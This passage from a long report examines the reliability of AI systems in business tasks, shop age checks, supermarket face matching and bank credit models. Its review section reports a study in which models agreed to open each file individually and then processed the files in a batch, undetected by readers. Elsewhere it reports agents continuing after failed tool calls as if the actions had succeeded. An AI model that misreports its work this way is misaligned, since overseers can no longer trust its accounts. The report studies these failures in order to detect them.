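Ahuja worked alone and chose the thresholds from practical experience. A script generated the documents for the first four tasks. This made the correct answers exact, but the documents were cleaner than real paperwork, which would probably produce more mistakes. The answer key still had one wrong entry, which listed a client as meeting a size test although the client's figures fell below every threshold. Two models therefore looked wrong when they were right, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.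 The study's automated checks missed the error, and Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result.

Answers tend to vary most when the output is open-ended, as in the comparison task. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) reports the same problem with AI that looks for themes in customer comments. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable of the models that gave enough valid answers, but many of the themes it found in one run had no match in the next. The mismatch grew as the number of comments rose from 100 to 5,000. A system that used a fixed taxonomy of themes showed no variation in 135 comparisons between runs. This is a good reason to fix a component's possible outputs in advance, although even a consistent system can make the same mistake every time.

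### How much a person still has to check

A tool that makes mistakes can still save work if it flags doubtful answers. The firm sends those to staff and accepts the rest, an approach researchers call selective prediction. The review burden is the share of output that staff must check to keep the remaining errors below a set limit.

Suppose a tool extracts 1,000 fields and gets 40 wrong, and the firm will tolerate 10 errors. Staff then need to find 30 errors. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its errors, they have to check about 750 fields, because every field is equally likely to be wrong. If the tool is always least confident when it is wrong, they have to check only 30. For real tools, the number is somewhere between 30 and 750.

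The firm has to choose a confidence threshold before it knows where the errors are. Ahuja simulated this with an error limit of 1 percent, setting each threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half.

| Set-up | Review burden | Configurations that stayed within the limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
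| Also checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

According to the paper's abstract, only the self-checking set-up failed to hold the error limit. But in the paper's results, the second set-up also broke the limit in 3 of 20 configurations. The self-checking set-up broke it in 4, which is too small a difference to separate the two.

Self-checking took more than twice as long as the plain set-up, and Ahuja detected no gain in accuracy. Accuracy improved in four configurations and got worse in eleven, which could be due to chance. Self-checking did make citations slightly more reliable, with 95.2 percent of cited passages occurring in the source, up from 93.3 percent in the second set-up.

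The 100 percent figure for the plain set-up is partly a matter of definition, because Ahuja reasons that staff have no basis for checking less than everything if a tool states no confidence. But every configuration extracted every field correctly, so a firm that had confirmed this on enough of its own documents could check a small random sample and still keep errors under 1 percent. The plain set-up's average error rate was 3.8 percent, and a tool with that rate would need random checks on about 74 percent of its output to meet the same limit. Asking for citations and confidence probably saves work, but less than the drop from 100 to 49 percent suggests.

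The confidence scores weren't very informative either. Average detectability was 63 percent in the second set-up and 65 percent in the third, both below Ahuja's threshold of 70 percent. On summaries it was 52 percent, barely better than chance. A firm that plans to rely on a supplier's confidence scores should therefore test them on its own documents first.

### Changing orders under a shop's policy

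In a document task, the model only gives an answer, but a refund handler also changes records. Researchers often test this kind of work with tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that the AI company Sierra launched in June 2024.

In the retail tasks, the model receives a shop's written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. Another language model plays the customer, who may want to cancel an order, return or exchange an item, or change an address. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents, reports that the simulated shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and that 7 of the model's 15 tools change records. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), the model must leave the shop's records in the correct state and tell the customer what they need to know to pass, with no partial credit.

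Tau-bench also has a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* attempts:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Researchers then average this over all the tasks. For example, a model that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at one task has a pass^2 of 36/45, or 80 percent, on that task.

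Consistency falls quickly as *k* grows. If each attempt has an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance that eight attempts all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

That figure assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that a model always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest. Its average and its pass^8 are then both 90 percent. A shop could use this model much more safely, because it could identify the requests the model gets wrong and send them to staff.

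Real models differ a lot in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 simulated business tasks and ran each one 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and got 47.5 percent of the tasks right all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have got only about 0.03 percent right every time, so its successes were heavily concentrated on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7 percent of attempts. It solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time, so a shop would find it much harder to predict which requests that model would get wrong.

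Retail was the easiest of the five business areas that Li and colleagues tested. Kimi-K3 had the highest success rate there, succeeding in 82.2 percent of attempts, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 80.7 percent. The average success rate across 14 models was 59 percent in retail and 33 percent in car insurance.

A failed attempt doesn't always harm the customer. About 80 percent of failures involved tool problems, such as a failed lookup that the model didn't recover from. In about 10 percent, the model made a change that left the records wrong, which is usually worse than doing nothing. Such changes accounted for only 2 percent of Claude Opus 5's failures, or roughly 7 in every 1,000 attempts. The true number of these changes may be higher, because Li and colleagues gave each failure a single label, and some models carried on after a tool error as if the action had succeeded.

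### What the retail scores leave out

Published scores on tau-bench itself are higher. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, which lists unverified results for 23 models, shows a top retail score of 91.9 percent on the benchmark's second version, by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model scored 68.6 percent on the retail tasks that Li and colleagues wrote. In October 2026 Meta reported 87.1 percent for its Muse Glimmer model, averaged over four runs of 110 retail tasks, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*.

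Some of these scores reflect faults in the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys. The retail tasks seem to have fewer faults, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired 12 of 92. It also found that the scoring could be too generous. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 56 of 342 retail attempts with an empty response and still scored 85.3 percent. Sierra has since corrected many tasks and tightened the scoring.

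A test can also miss a serious fault because its data is simpler than real data. In tau-bench, the model can look customers up by name and zip code, and no two of the 500 customers share both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer with the same details. The lookup returned only one of the two, and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong person's account. More reasoning would probably not have helped, because nothing the models saw suggested that another customer existed. Once the lookup returned every match, the wrong changes stopped. A retailer with millions of customers will have many such pairs, and it can fix the problem in ordinary software without changing the model.

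Models do worse when the policy is long. In March 2026 the third version of the benchmark added a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch completed about 25 percent of the tasks, and only 40 percent when it received exactly the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists a best score of 51.3 percent by the start of December, from Qwen3.8 Max. At that score, a bank still couldn't let such a system handle disputed card payments alone. It would do better to give each component a narrow job and a short policy.

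Telephone calls add another source of error. Sierra found that text-based models that reason before answering completed about 85 percent of tasks, while voice systems completed 26 to 38 percent with realistic background noise and interruptions. The main problem was identifying the caller, because a system that mishears one letter of a name or email address can't find the account. A shop that tested its refund handler on typed messages would have to test it again before connecting it to a phone line.

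### Closing a company's books

Mistakes are harder to contain when each piece of work builds on the one before. In 2025 the company Penrose published AccountingBench, a test in which models closed the books each month for a real software company, using a year of its financial data. Closing the books means recording the month's transactions, checking them against bank and other records, and producing final balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models were typically within 1 percent of a human accountant's balances after the first month, but were later off by more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

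The models had to start each month from their own earlier work, so an error in January could make February wrong. A firm can limit this by having an accountant approve each month's balances before the next month begins. The result comes from one company and from models that are now well out of date, but newer models would face the same problem unless they made no errors or found their earlier ones.

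*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, followed in July 2026. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten invented companies. Each task has about 14 yes-or-no criteria on average. Nine models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria. No model fully completed more than 21.5 percent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6 percent in all eight.

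Most failures of the three leading models came from faulty reasoning rather than missing a document. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* gives the example of a model that finds a discrepancy early but leaves it out of the final entry. ERP News reported accuracy above 90 percent on the smaller tasks of classifying transactions and making single journal entries, but a significant drop on the month-end close.

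The test behind the 2.6 percent figure is harsher than it looks, because the grader is an AI model that makes mistakes. Compared with the majority view of three experts, it wrongly rejected 21 of the 820 criteria that the answers had met. Half of the tasks have ten criteria or more. If the grader's mistakes were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria would have about a 77 percent chance of full marks, and a perfect accountant would get full marks eight times in a row on only about one such task in eight. The mistakes probably aren't independent, so the true figures would be higher. The models are still far from reliable, but a firm that scores its own system this way should first check how often a perfect answer would get full marks.

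Scores have risen since July. By late November the highest share of criteria met was 71.5 percent, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. That version has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the change of tasks may explain part of the rise. Each task also starts from a single month-end, so a good score doesn't show that a model could keep a company's books accurate for a year.

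### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The usual fallback is human review, and a calculation of review burden assumes that the reviewer spots every mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 fields with 40 mistakes, suppose staff check the 500 least confident answers, which contain 30 of the mistakes. Perfect reviewers would leave 10 mistakes, exactly the limit. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes they see would leave 16, but could get back under the limit by checking all 1,000 fields, which would leave 8. Reviewers who catch 70 percent would leave 12 even after checking every field, so the firm would need a better tool or a second check.

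Reviewers also have to act on the tool's warnings. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which senior accountants stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. This is a serious problem for selective prediction, which saves work only if people look harder at the flagged answers. Experience can't be assigned at random, so the difference may have other causes, such as how much time senior staff can spend on a doubtful entry. Still, a firm that gives the review queue to its newest employees should measure how often they change the flagged answers.

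Experts also disagree with each other. The three experts who checked the AI grader for Benchek and colleagues each marked the same 1,687 criteria, and all three agreed on 89 percent. On average, each expert differed from the majority on 3.6 percent of the criteria, compared with 2.9 percent for the AI grader, even though each expert's own vote counted towards the majority. For narrow questions with a clear answer, an AI check may be about as reliable as one expert, but we can infer little from these figures about whether either would notice a problem that nobody had asked about.

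Careful manual review can find many errors. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests service agents on emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand in addition to running automated checks, and found 101 that needed correction. The reviewers worked from written criteria and looked at every task. Someone working quickly through a queue of refunds would probably catch a smaller share of errors.

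Reviewers who see only an AI's written answer may be unable to tell whether it followed its instructions. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open each file in a set individually, as an auditor might. Under default conditions, none did so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then processed the files in a batch ten times out of ten. Shin also asked nine people to judge from the written answers alone whether a model had followed the instruction. They recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Reviewers can see which files a model opened by checking the log of its actions.

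Removing the batch-processing tool raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent. A firm that wants an AI component to read every invoice should therefore remove that tool rather than tell the component not to use it. The firm should also show reviewers the log beside the answer.

Shin goes too far in arguing that nobody could reliably detect the problem from text. The theorem behind the argument shows that a reader can't get more information from a text than it contains, but a text can contain clues. If an invoice includes an obvious error and the AI's report doesn't mention it, a reader who knows about the error has good reason to doubt that the AI opened that invoice. Shin also worked alone, and newer models have since replaced the ones Shin used, so compliance may be better now.

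A firm can measure how much its own reviewers reduce errors. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes an experiment on tau-bench's retail tasks that sends a random half of an agent's proposed actions to a second AI model for review and carries out the rest directly. A shop could similarly send a random half of low-value refunds to staff for review, then have someone else check a sample from both groups and compare the error rates. The AI reviewer in the experiment is given the policy and the conversation but can't look anything up in the shop's database, so it couldn't detect that two customers share a name and zip code. Staff who review refunds should have access to the customer records.

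Planting known mistakes among the real cases is a cheaper way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. If they catch 80 out of 100 planted mistakes, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The planted mistakes must resemble the component's real mistakes, and the software must remove the planted ones before any money moves.

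## Trials in shops of age checks and face matching

Since a guard can't check an age estimate, a shop has to limit the damage from mistakes through how it uses the estimate. The camera and software produce a number, such as 26.4 years, and the till compares it with a threshold well above the legal age. In British trials in 2022, retailers set thresholds between 25 and 30 for a legal limit of 18. The till approved buyers whose estimate reached the threshold and sent everyone else to staff, so the software never refused a sale on its own.

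With a threshold of 25, the estimator has to overestimate a 17-year-old's age by more than seven years before a child gets alcohol. The threshold also delays young adults, since a 22-year-old whose age the software estimates perfectly still has to wait for staff. British shops already worked this way without software. Under a policy called Challenge 25, staff are supposed to ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25.

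### The laboratory results

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test of age estimators. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages it knows. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and an edition updated to August 2025 gives results for 33 algorithms.

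The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is wrong in either direction. For people aged 18 to 24, the better algorithms were wrong by two to three years on good photographs. But this measure treats an underestimate and an overestimate alike, and only a large overestimate lets a child buy alcohol. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for age checks and count two other errors:

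- A false positive is someone below the legal age whose estimate is at or above the threshold.
- A false negative is someone at or above the legal age whose estimate is below the threshold.

Under these definitions, estimating a 17-year-old's age as 24 is not an error, because the till would still call staff, but estimating a 20-year-old's age as 20 is an error, because the till would call staff for an adult. The report rejects the argument that young adults should expect to show ID, since the threshold is above 18 only because the technology is imperfect.

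The British trials used technology from Yoti, so the table gives results for its July 2025 algorithm as an example. It shows how often the algorithm estimated, from photographs taken in US immigration offices, that people of each age were at or above each of two age thresholds.

| Actual age | Estimated at 25 or over | Estimated at 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
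| 16 | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 17 | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| 18 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| 19 | 15.9% | 4.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 28 cuts wrong approvals of 17-year-olds by more than two-thirds. It also raises the share of adults sent to staff from 9 to 15 percent, if customers' ages are spread evenly between 18 and 71. A shop near a university would send a far larger share of adults to staff.

NIST also combines the ages into one score, which is meant to give most weight to 17-year-olds because they are the most likely to try to buy alcohol. At a threshold of 25, the published score for this algorithm is 1.6 percent, but applying the weights the report describes to the rates in the table gives about 5 percent. The reason for the difference isn't clear, so a shop should use the figures for each age instead.

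Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reported that the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25 on the immigration-office photographs was 4.7 percent in May 2024. Its *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reported 2.4 percent by that autumn. Its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that an algorithm from the German company Dermalog reached 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1 percentage point, in May 2026. The earlier figures match NIST's results for 17-year-olds on this type of photograph, so the 2026 figure probably also describes 17-year-olds on these photographs.

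Dermalog's previous algorithm, from January 2025, had wrongly passed 15.2 percent of 17-year-olds in the same kind of test. A shop that knows its supplier but not the algorithm's version therefore knows little about how accurate its age estimator is.

### Who gets misjudged

NIST also reports results by sex and by region of birth, which it uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. With a threshold of 25, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm gave these false positive rates for 17-year-olds:

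| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% |

The margins of error are fairly wide, at 3 percentage points for the East African girls, but the gap between girls and boys is too large to be due to chance. Most of the algorithms passed girls more often than boys. This mistake gives girls less protection than boys get. Because it doesn't delay or embarrass them, they are unlikely to complain, and a shop that watched only for complaints would miss the problem.

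No algorithm was best for every group and every kind of photograph. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that Yoti had the lowest mean error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest false positive rate for Challenge 25. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, September 2026) reported that rankings also shifted with image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age. A retailer should therefore choose a supplier using the results for its own threshold and customers, not the overall ranking.

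### From the photograph to the till

NIST tests on immigration-office photographs, which have plain backgrounds and even lighting and show people without glasses. It also tests on photographs that officers take with a webcam at border crossings. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on one algorithm, describes these as often off-angle and badly lit, so they are probably closer to what a self-checkout camera captures. In May 2024, the lowest false positive rate was 4.7 percent on the office photographs and 13 percent on the border photographs.

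Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, make-up, attempts to fool the camera, or sessions that allow retries. Retries matter because the estimate for one face changes from moment to moment. When the researchers ran the algorithms on a one-minute video of one of the report's authors, the estimates varied even while he sat still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A till that allows five attempts gives a 17-year-old five chances to be estimated at 25, so the shop should probably allow only one.

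Other errors recur for the same person. NIST bought hundreds of self-portraits from the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. The algorithms mostly overestimated his age, often by around five years, and the error persisted for much of the period. A teenager whose age was overestimated in the same way would pass on most visits and might tell friends.

### The British trials of 2022

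The Home Office, which is responsible for alcohol licensing in England and Wales, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards ran nine trials of age estimation and digital ID apps across England in 2022, according to their *Age verification technology in alcohol sales* (2021, updated 2022). Four of the participants belonged to the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group, whose members include Tesco, Asda and Sainsbury's, and the group published its own evaluation. The group is an interested party, since it argued that the government should permit the technology, but it was open about what went wrong.

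Three of the four retailers put the technology in self-checkout areas, and the fourth put it at collection lockers in a car park. About 99,800 people used it, or 46 percent of the customers who bought age-restricted products other than tobacco in those areas. Almost all of them used age estimation rather than the digital ID app. The retailers identified no under-age sales.

Two retailers also sent in test buyers aged 18 and 19. One set its age threshold at 28 and made 20 test purchases, and the other set its threshold at 30 and made 30 test purchases. The software sent the buyer to staff all 50 times. The group described this as a 100 percent rejection rate and concluded that the technology was more accurate and consistent than people at deciding whom to challenge.

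With no failures in 50 tests, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.8 percent for this mix of the two set-ups. Taken separately, the limits are about 14 percent at the threshold of 28 and 10 percent at 30. On NIST's photographs, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm estimated that about 3.6 percent of 18- and 19-year-olds were 28 or over. An estimator with that error rate would have had a roughly even chance of passing all 20 of the first retailer's tests, so the result can't distinguish a very good estimator from a decent one.

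The test buyers were older than the children the law protects, and estimators are less likely to pass a younger face, so the failure rate for 16-year-olds was probably lower than for the buyers. But to show that the software did better than staff, the retailers would have had to send the same buyers to staffed tills in the same stores.

### What 99,800 users can't show

Only under-age users count towards the failure rate, and nobody knows how many of the 99,800 users were under age. The trial therefore doesn't support the failure rate of below 1 in 33,000 that the same formula would give if applied to all 99,800.

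If 1,000 of the users were under 18 and the software wrongly approved 2 percent of them, twenty children would have bought alcohol. If only ten users were under 18, the same software would most likely have approved none of them. If no users were under 18, the trial would provide no evidence about children. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group itself thought it reasonable to assume that people who looked younger than the threshold chose the ordinary check, which would mean few users were under age.

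The retailers also had little chance of noticing a wrong approval. When the software approved a buyer, it didn't call staff to look at the buyer's face, and it deleted the photograph immediately after estimating the age. Deletion protects customers' privacy, but it meant that nobody could check a sample later. "No underage sales were identified" is therefore a much weaker statement than "no underage sales took place". Tests with volunteers of known age who let the shop keep their pictures would provide better evidence.

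### Faults on the shop floor

The most useful findings of the trials concerned things that a laboratory test of the algorithm would have missed.

Two retailers stopped their live age-estimation trials for five weeks, about a fifth of a six-month trial, because of a previously unnoticed configuration fault. Staff went back to checking ages themselves while Yoti investigated, and the trials restarted after a full quality check. The fallback worked, which is a strength of the design, but the algorithm's accuracy on test photographs had not revealed the fault.

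Sunlight and shop lighting increased the number of failed scans. Some customers couldn't find the camera or ran out of time. The cameras' fixed angle also excluded anyone 1.5 metres tall or shorter, including customers in wheelchairs. Those customers could still buy alcohol by asking staff, but a shop that offers a faster service to everyone except wheelchair users may well have a legal problem. Fixing this requires a wider lens or a lower camera rather than a retrained model.

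The retailers asked for regular monitoring in the stores before any wider use, and for a way to turn the software off remotely and immediately "if another anti-spoofing loophole was detected". Spoofing means fooling the camera, for example with a photograph, and the word "another" implies that somebody had already found a way to do it. A remote switch lets a chain close such a loophole in every store within minutes instead of waiting for each manager to act, but the stores need enough staff on duty to take over the checks.

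The estimator couldn't detect buyers who were drunk or who were buying for a child waiting outside. Staff still had to look for both, and the group thought staff had more time for this because they checked fewer IDs. At first, however, customers needed so much help that the workload rose.

ECR Group's *Age Verification at Self Checkout* gives some results for one participant, the Co-op, which ran its trial in four stores, mostly in areas with many students. More than 60 percent of shoppers agreed to be photographed when the till offered the option, and the software passed more than 50 percent as over 25. NIST's laboratory figures suggest a pass rate of around 90 percent for an even spread of adults, but students are mostly under 25. A retailer that planned its staffing from the 90 percent figure would have badly underestimated how many age checks staff would have to do.

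Retailers had also hoped for less abuse of staff. ECR Group reports that age checks account for up to 75 percent of abusive incidents in some stores. The Retail of Alcohol Standards Group thought it logical that fewer checks would mean fewer conflicts, but found no perceivable effect on staff safety during the trial. Six months in a handful of stores may have been too short and small a trial to detect one.

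### What the law allows now

The trials did not lead to permission for age estimation. The government consulted on the question in early 2024 and published its decision that December in *Alcohol licensing* (2024). The consultation received 251 complete responses from police, licensing authorities, businesses and members of the public. Of these, 72 percent favoured allowing digital identities, while 56 percent favoured allowing age estimation and similar technology and 35 percent opposed it. Respondents' objections to age estimation and similar technology included concerns about accuracy, privacy and the effect on protected groups.

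Ministers accepted digital identities but turned down age estimation for the time being, saying that no official framework covered the technology. They did not say that it had failed in the trials.

| | Digital proof of age | Facial age estimation |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | A certified service confirms the buyer's age from identity evidence it has already checked | Software estimates age from a photograph |
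| Alcohol sales in England and Wales | Allowed since 15 September 2026, if the shop chooses | Not allowed, even as a test |
| Official certification | Against the government's trust framework for digital identity | Not available under that framework |
| Likeliest way for a child to get through | Using an adult's phone or account | Looking older |

Before the change, a buyer who looked under age had to show a document with a photograph, a date of birth and either an ultraviolet mark or a hologram, which a phone screen can't carry. The Home Office laid the new regulations in June 2026, as OfDIA's *Enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol age checks* (2026) announced.

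OfDIA's *Progress towards enabling the use of digital verification services for alcohol sales* (2026) lists the conditions that the Home Office was considering in January. One was that the service should tie the identity to its owner both when issuing it and when the owner presents it, which is meant to stop a teenager from passing the check with an older brother's phone. Another was that the shop should validate the proof electronically, because looking at a screen isn't normally a reliable way to detect a fake. The law firm TLT, in *Digital age verification key considerations for operators* (2026), advises businesses to review their licence permissions and age-check policies before they start using digital age verification.

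A safety case is easier to make for digital proof of age than for an age estimator, where the argument has to rest on statistics about faces. An ordinary guard in the shop's software can check that a registered service issued the proof and that it confirms the right age. The remaining doubts are about who is holding the phone and how well the service checked the original documents.

The ban on testing makes those statistics harder to get. A licensed shop can't run a better trial than the one in 2022, and results from German supermarkets don't transfer directly. A supplier could still run tests with volunteers in a mock store. The government's caution is defensible while nobody has set a pass mark. But a framework would need one, and choosing a sensible one requires the kind of evidence that the ban makes harder to collect.

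### Face matching in New Zealand supermarkets

Face matching uses similar cameras to compare each shopper with a watchlist of people the store has banned, whereas age estimation doesn't require identifying the shopper. A wrong age estimate may delay an adult by two minutes, but a false match can lead staff to accuse an innocent person in public.

Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery cooperative whose stores include the New World and PAK'nSAVE supermarkets, tried face matching in 25 stores in 2024. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner investigated and reported in June 2025. The system made 225,972,004 scans, many of the same people on different visits. It raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 as matches.

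That leaves 534 alerts without a confirmed match. This is 31 percent of all alerts, but only about 1 for every 420,000 of the 226 million scans. The 31 percent is closer to what staff experience, because they see only the alerts. Some of the 534 alerts may have been correct, for instance if the shopper left before anyone could check. Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlists walked in without causing an alert.

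The safeguards bounded the system fairly tightly:

- Stores put people on the watchlist only for seriously harmful behaviour, especially violence, and did not share their lists with each other.
- Staff could not add children, young people under 18 or vulnerable people.
- The system deleted nearly all the images within a minute if they didn't match.
- Two trained members of staff had to verify an alert before anyone acted on it.
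- Foodstuffs raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 90 to 92.5 percent during the trial, to reduce false matches.

Staff still misidentified people. In the best-known case, in April 2024, staff at a Rotorua supermarket mistook a Māori woman for someone the store had banned. Foodstuffs blamed human error, but that doesn't help the safety case much, because the human check was the safeguard against the software's errors. Two people who look at the same pair of pictures, both knowing that the computer has reported a match, may well make the same mistake.

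The Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scanning every shopper was highly intrusive, but the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. He asked for improvements before any permanent or wider use. He was also concerned about accuracy for Māori and Pacific people because the software had not been trained on New Zealand's population. The finding applies only to this set-up, so a store that shares its watchlist or drops the second check can't rely on it. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had much weaker safeguards and a far worse outcome.

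### Whether it reduced violence

Face matching is intrusive, so it needs a benefit to justify it. An independent evaluation for Foodstuffs estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent, by comparison with stores that didn't have it. This is better evidence than the British age trials produced, because a comparison group helps separate the system's effect from a general rise or fall in crime.

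The estimate is still uncertain. Suppose comparison stores recorded 600 serious incidents and similar trial stores recorded 504, which is 16 percent fewer. Even if every incident were independent, the true reduction could be from about 5 to 25 percent. Real incidents aren't independent, since one violent shopper may cause several, and that widens the range.

The incident counts may also be unreliable, because staff record them and may record more incidents, or describe them differently, when they have a new security system. Banned shoppers may have gone to other supermarkets, in which case the trial stores became safer without the town as a whole becoming safer. A longer trial that assigned stores at random and counted incidents at neighbouring shops would resolve more of these doubts. The evidence makes a modest benefit likely but doesn't give a reliable figure for its size.

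Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal reached a similar balance in February 2026. The hardware chain Bunnings had matched shoppers' faces against a watchlist in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021, and the Privacy Commissioner decided in 2024 that this broke the law. The tribunal overturned the main part of that decision. It accepted that Bunnings could use the system without shoppers' consent for the limited purpose of dealing with serious crime and protecting people from violence, but agreed with the Commissioner that the company had not told customers enough about it.

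Quick deletion of the images counted in the retailer's favour in both countries but, as in the British trials, it also removes the material an assessor would need to find missed cases. A supermarket can measure its misses without keeping shoppers' pictures by putting consenting employees on the watchlist and having them walk through the door at different times of day, with and without hats and glasses. If 60 employees do this and the system misses six, the true miss rate for people like them is probably between about 4 and 21 percent.

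## Validation and monitoring of models in use at banks and lenders

Lenders eventually find out which borrowers defaulted, whereas a shop that deletes its photographs never learns which children its age estimator let through. But defaults can take a year or more to appear, and lenders rarely find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Banks need ways to check a credit-scoring model despite the delay and the missing outcomes.

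### Purpose and independent review

Suppose a US bank builds a model for personal loans of up to $10,000. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will fall three payments behind within 12 months, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10 percent. The Federal Reserve's non-binding *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) describes most of the checks such a model should go through.

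The developers start by writing down the model's purpose, including the product, the customers and the decisions that will depend on it. Someone will probably want to use the same score for credit cards later, and the document will show that nobody tested it for that. How thoroughly the bank should check the model also depends on its purpose and the amount of lending involved.

People who did not build the model then review the reasoning behind it. They ask why each input should predict default, where the data came from and what the developers assumed when data was missing. For example, if all the training loans date from years when government payments helped borrowers keep up, the reviewers should doubt the estimates before they see any test results. The Federal Reserve accepts that for some models, measuring how the inputs affect the score or comparing the model with another one is more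 practical than reviewing the theory behind it.

### Tests on later loans

The bank should test the model on loans made after those used to train it. If the developers take loans from 2021 to 2023 and set aside a random tenth for testing, the test borrowers faced the same economic conditions as the training borrowers. Loans from 2024 give a more realistic test.

Ranking power is the model's ability to give riskier borrowers higher estimates of default risk. Testers measure it as the chance that a random defaulter had a higher estimate than a random borrower who repaid, so a useless model would score 50 percent. No model gets close to 100 percent on ordinary loans, because some people default after an illness or job loss that no one could have predicted from their credit record. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated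 applicants whose true chances of default they knew. Even ranking applicants by those true chances scored about 87 percent, and the paper's model almost matched that.

A model can keep its ranking power and lose its calibration, so that its estimates no longer match the actual default rates, as in these invented figures:

| Risk band | Estimated default rate | Loans from 2023 | Loans from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
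| Low | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Medium | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| High | 9% | 9% | 18% |

In 2024 the bands are still in the right order, but borrowers in every band default twice as often as the model estimated. The bank charges most of them too little interest, and it lends to people with an 18 percent chance of default although its limit is 10 percent. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that overall accuracy figures can hide this problem. The bank can fix it fairly easily by rescaling the estimates using recent outcomes, which doesn't change the order of the applicants. Conversely, a model that gave everyone the average default rate would be well calibrated overall but couldn't rank anyone.

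Testers need many loans to check calibration. In a band of 400 loans with an estimated default rate of 5 percent, chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29 defaults.

A model with good overall results can still be wrong about individual applicants. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the typical error could turn a true 10 percent chance of default into an estimate of 8 or 12 percent. At a bank with a 10 percent limit, that error would decide whether the applicant got the loan.

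Validators also compare the model with an alternative, often a traditional scorecard, on the same loans. If a model made of hundreds of decision trees ranks borrowers only slightly better than the scorecard, the bank may reasonably choose the scorecard because it makes refusals much easier to explain. Where the two models give very different estimates for the same person, at least one is wrong, so those cases are worth examining.

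### Approval with limits

The bank then approves the model for its stated purpose and sets limits on its use. It might restrict the model to applicants with at least two years of credit history, send everyone else to an underwriter, and let the approval expire after a year unless the validators renew it.

Validation normally comes before first use. The Federal Reserve allows exceptions, for example when there is an urgent business need, if the bank tells the people who rely on the model about its limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A cap on total lending would be one such restriction.

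### The population stability index

A bank can check within days whether its applicants have changed. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share the bank expected, usually from the data it used to build the model. If *e* is the expected share and *a* the actual share, the index is the sum over all bands of

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*).

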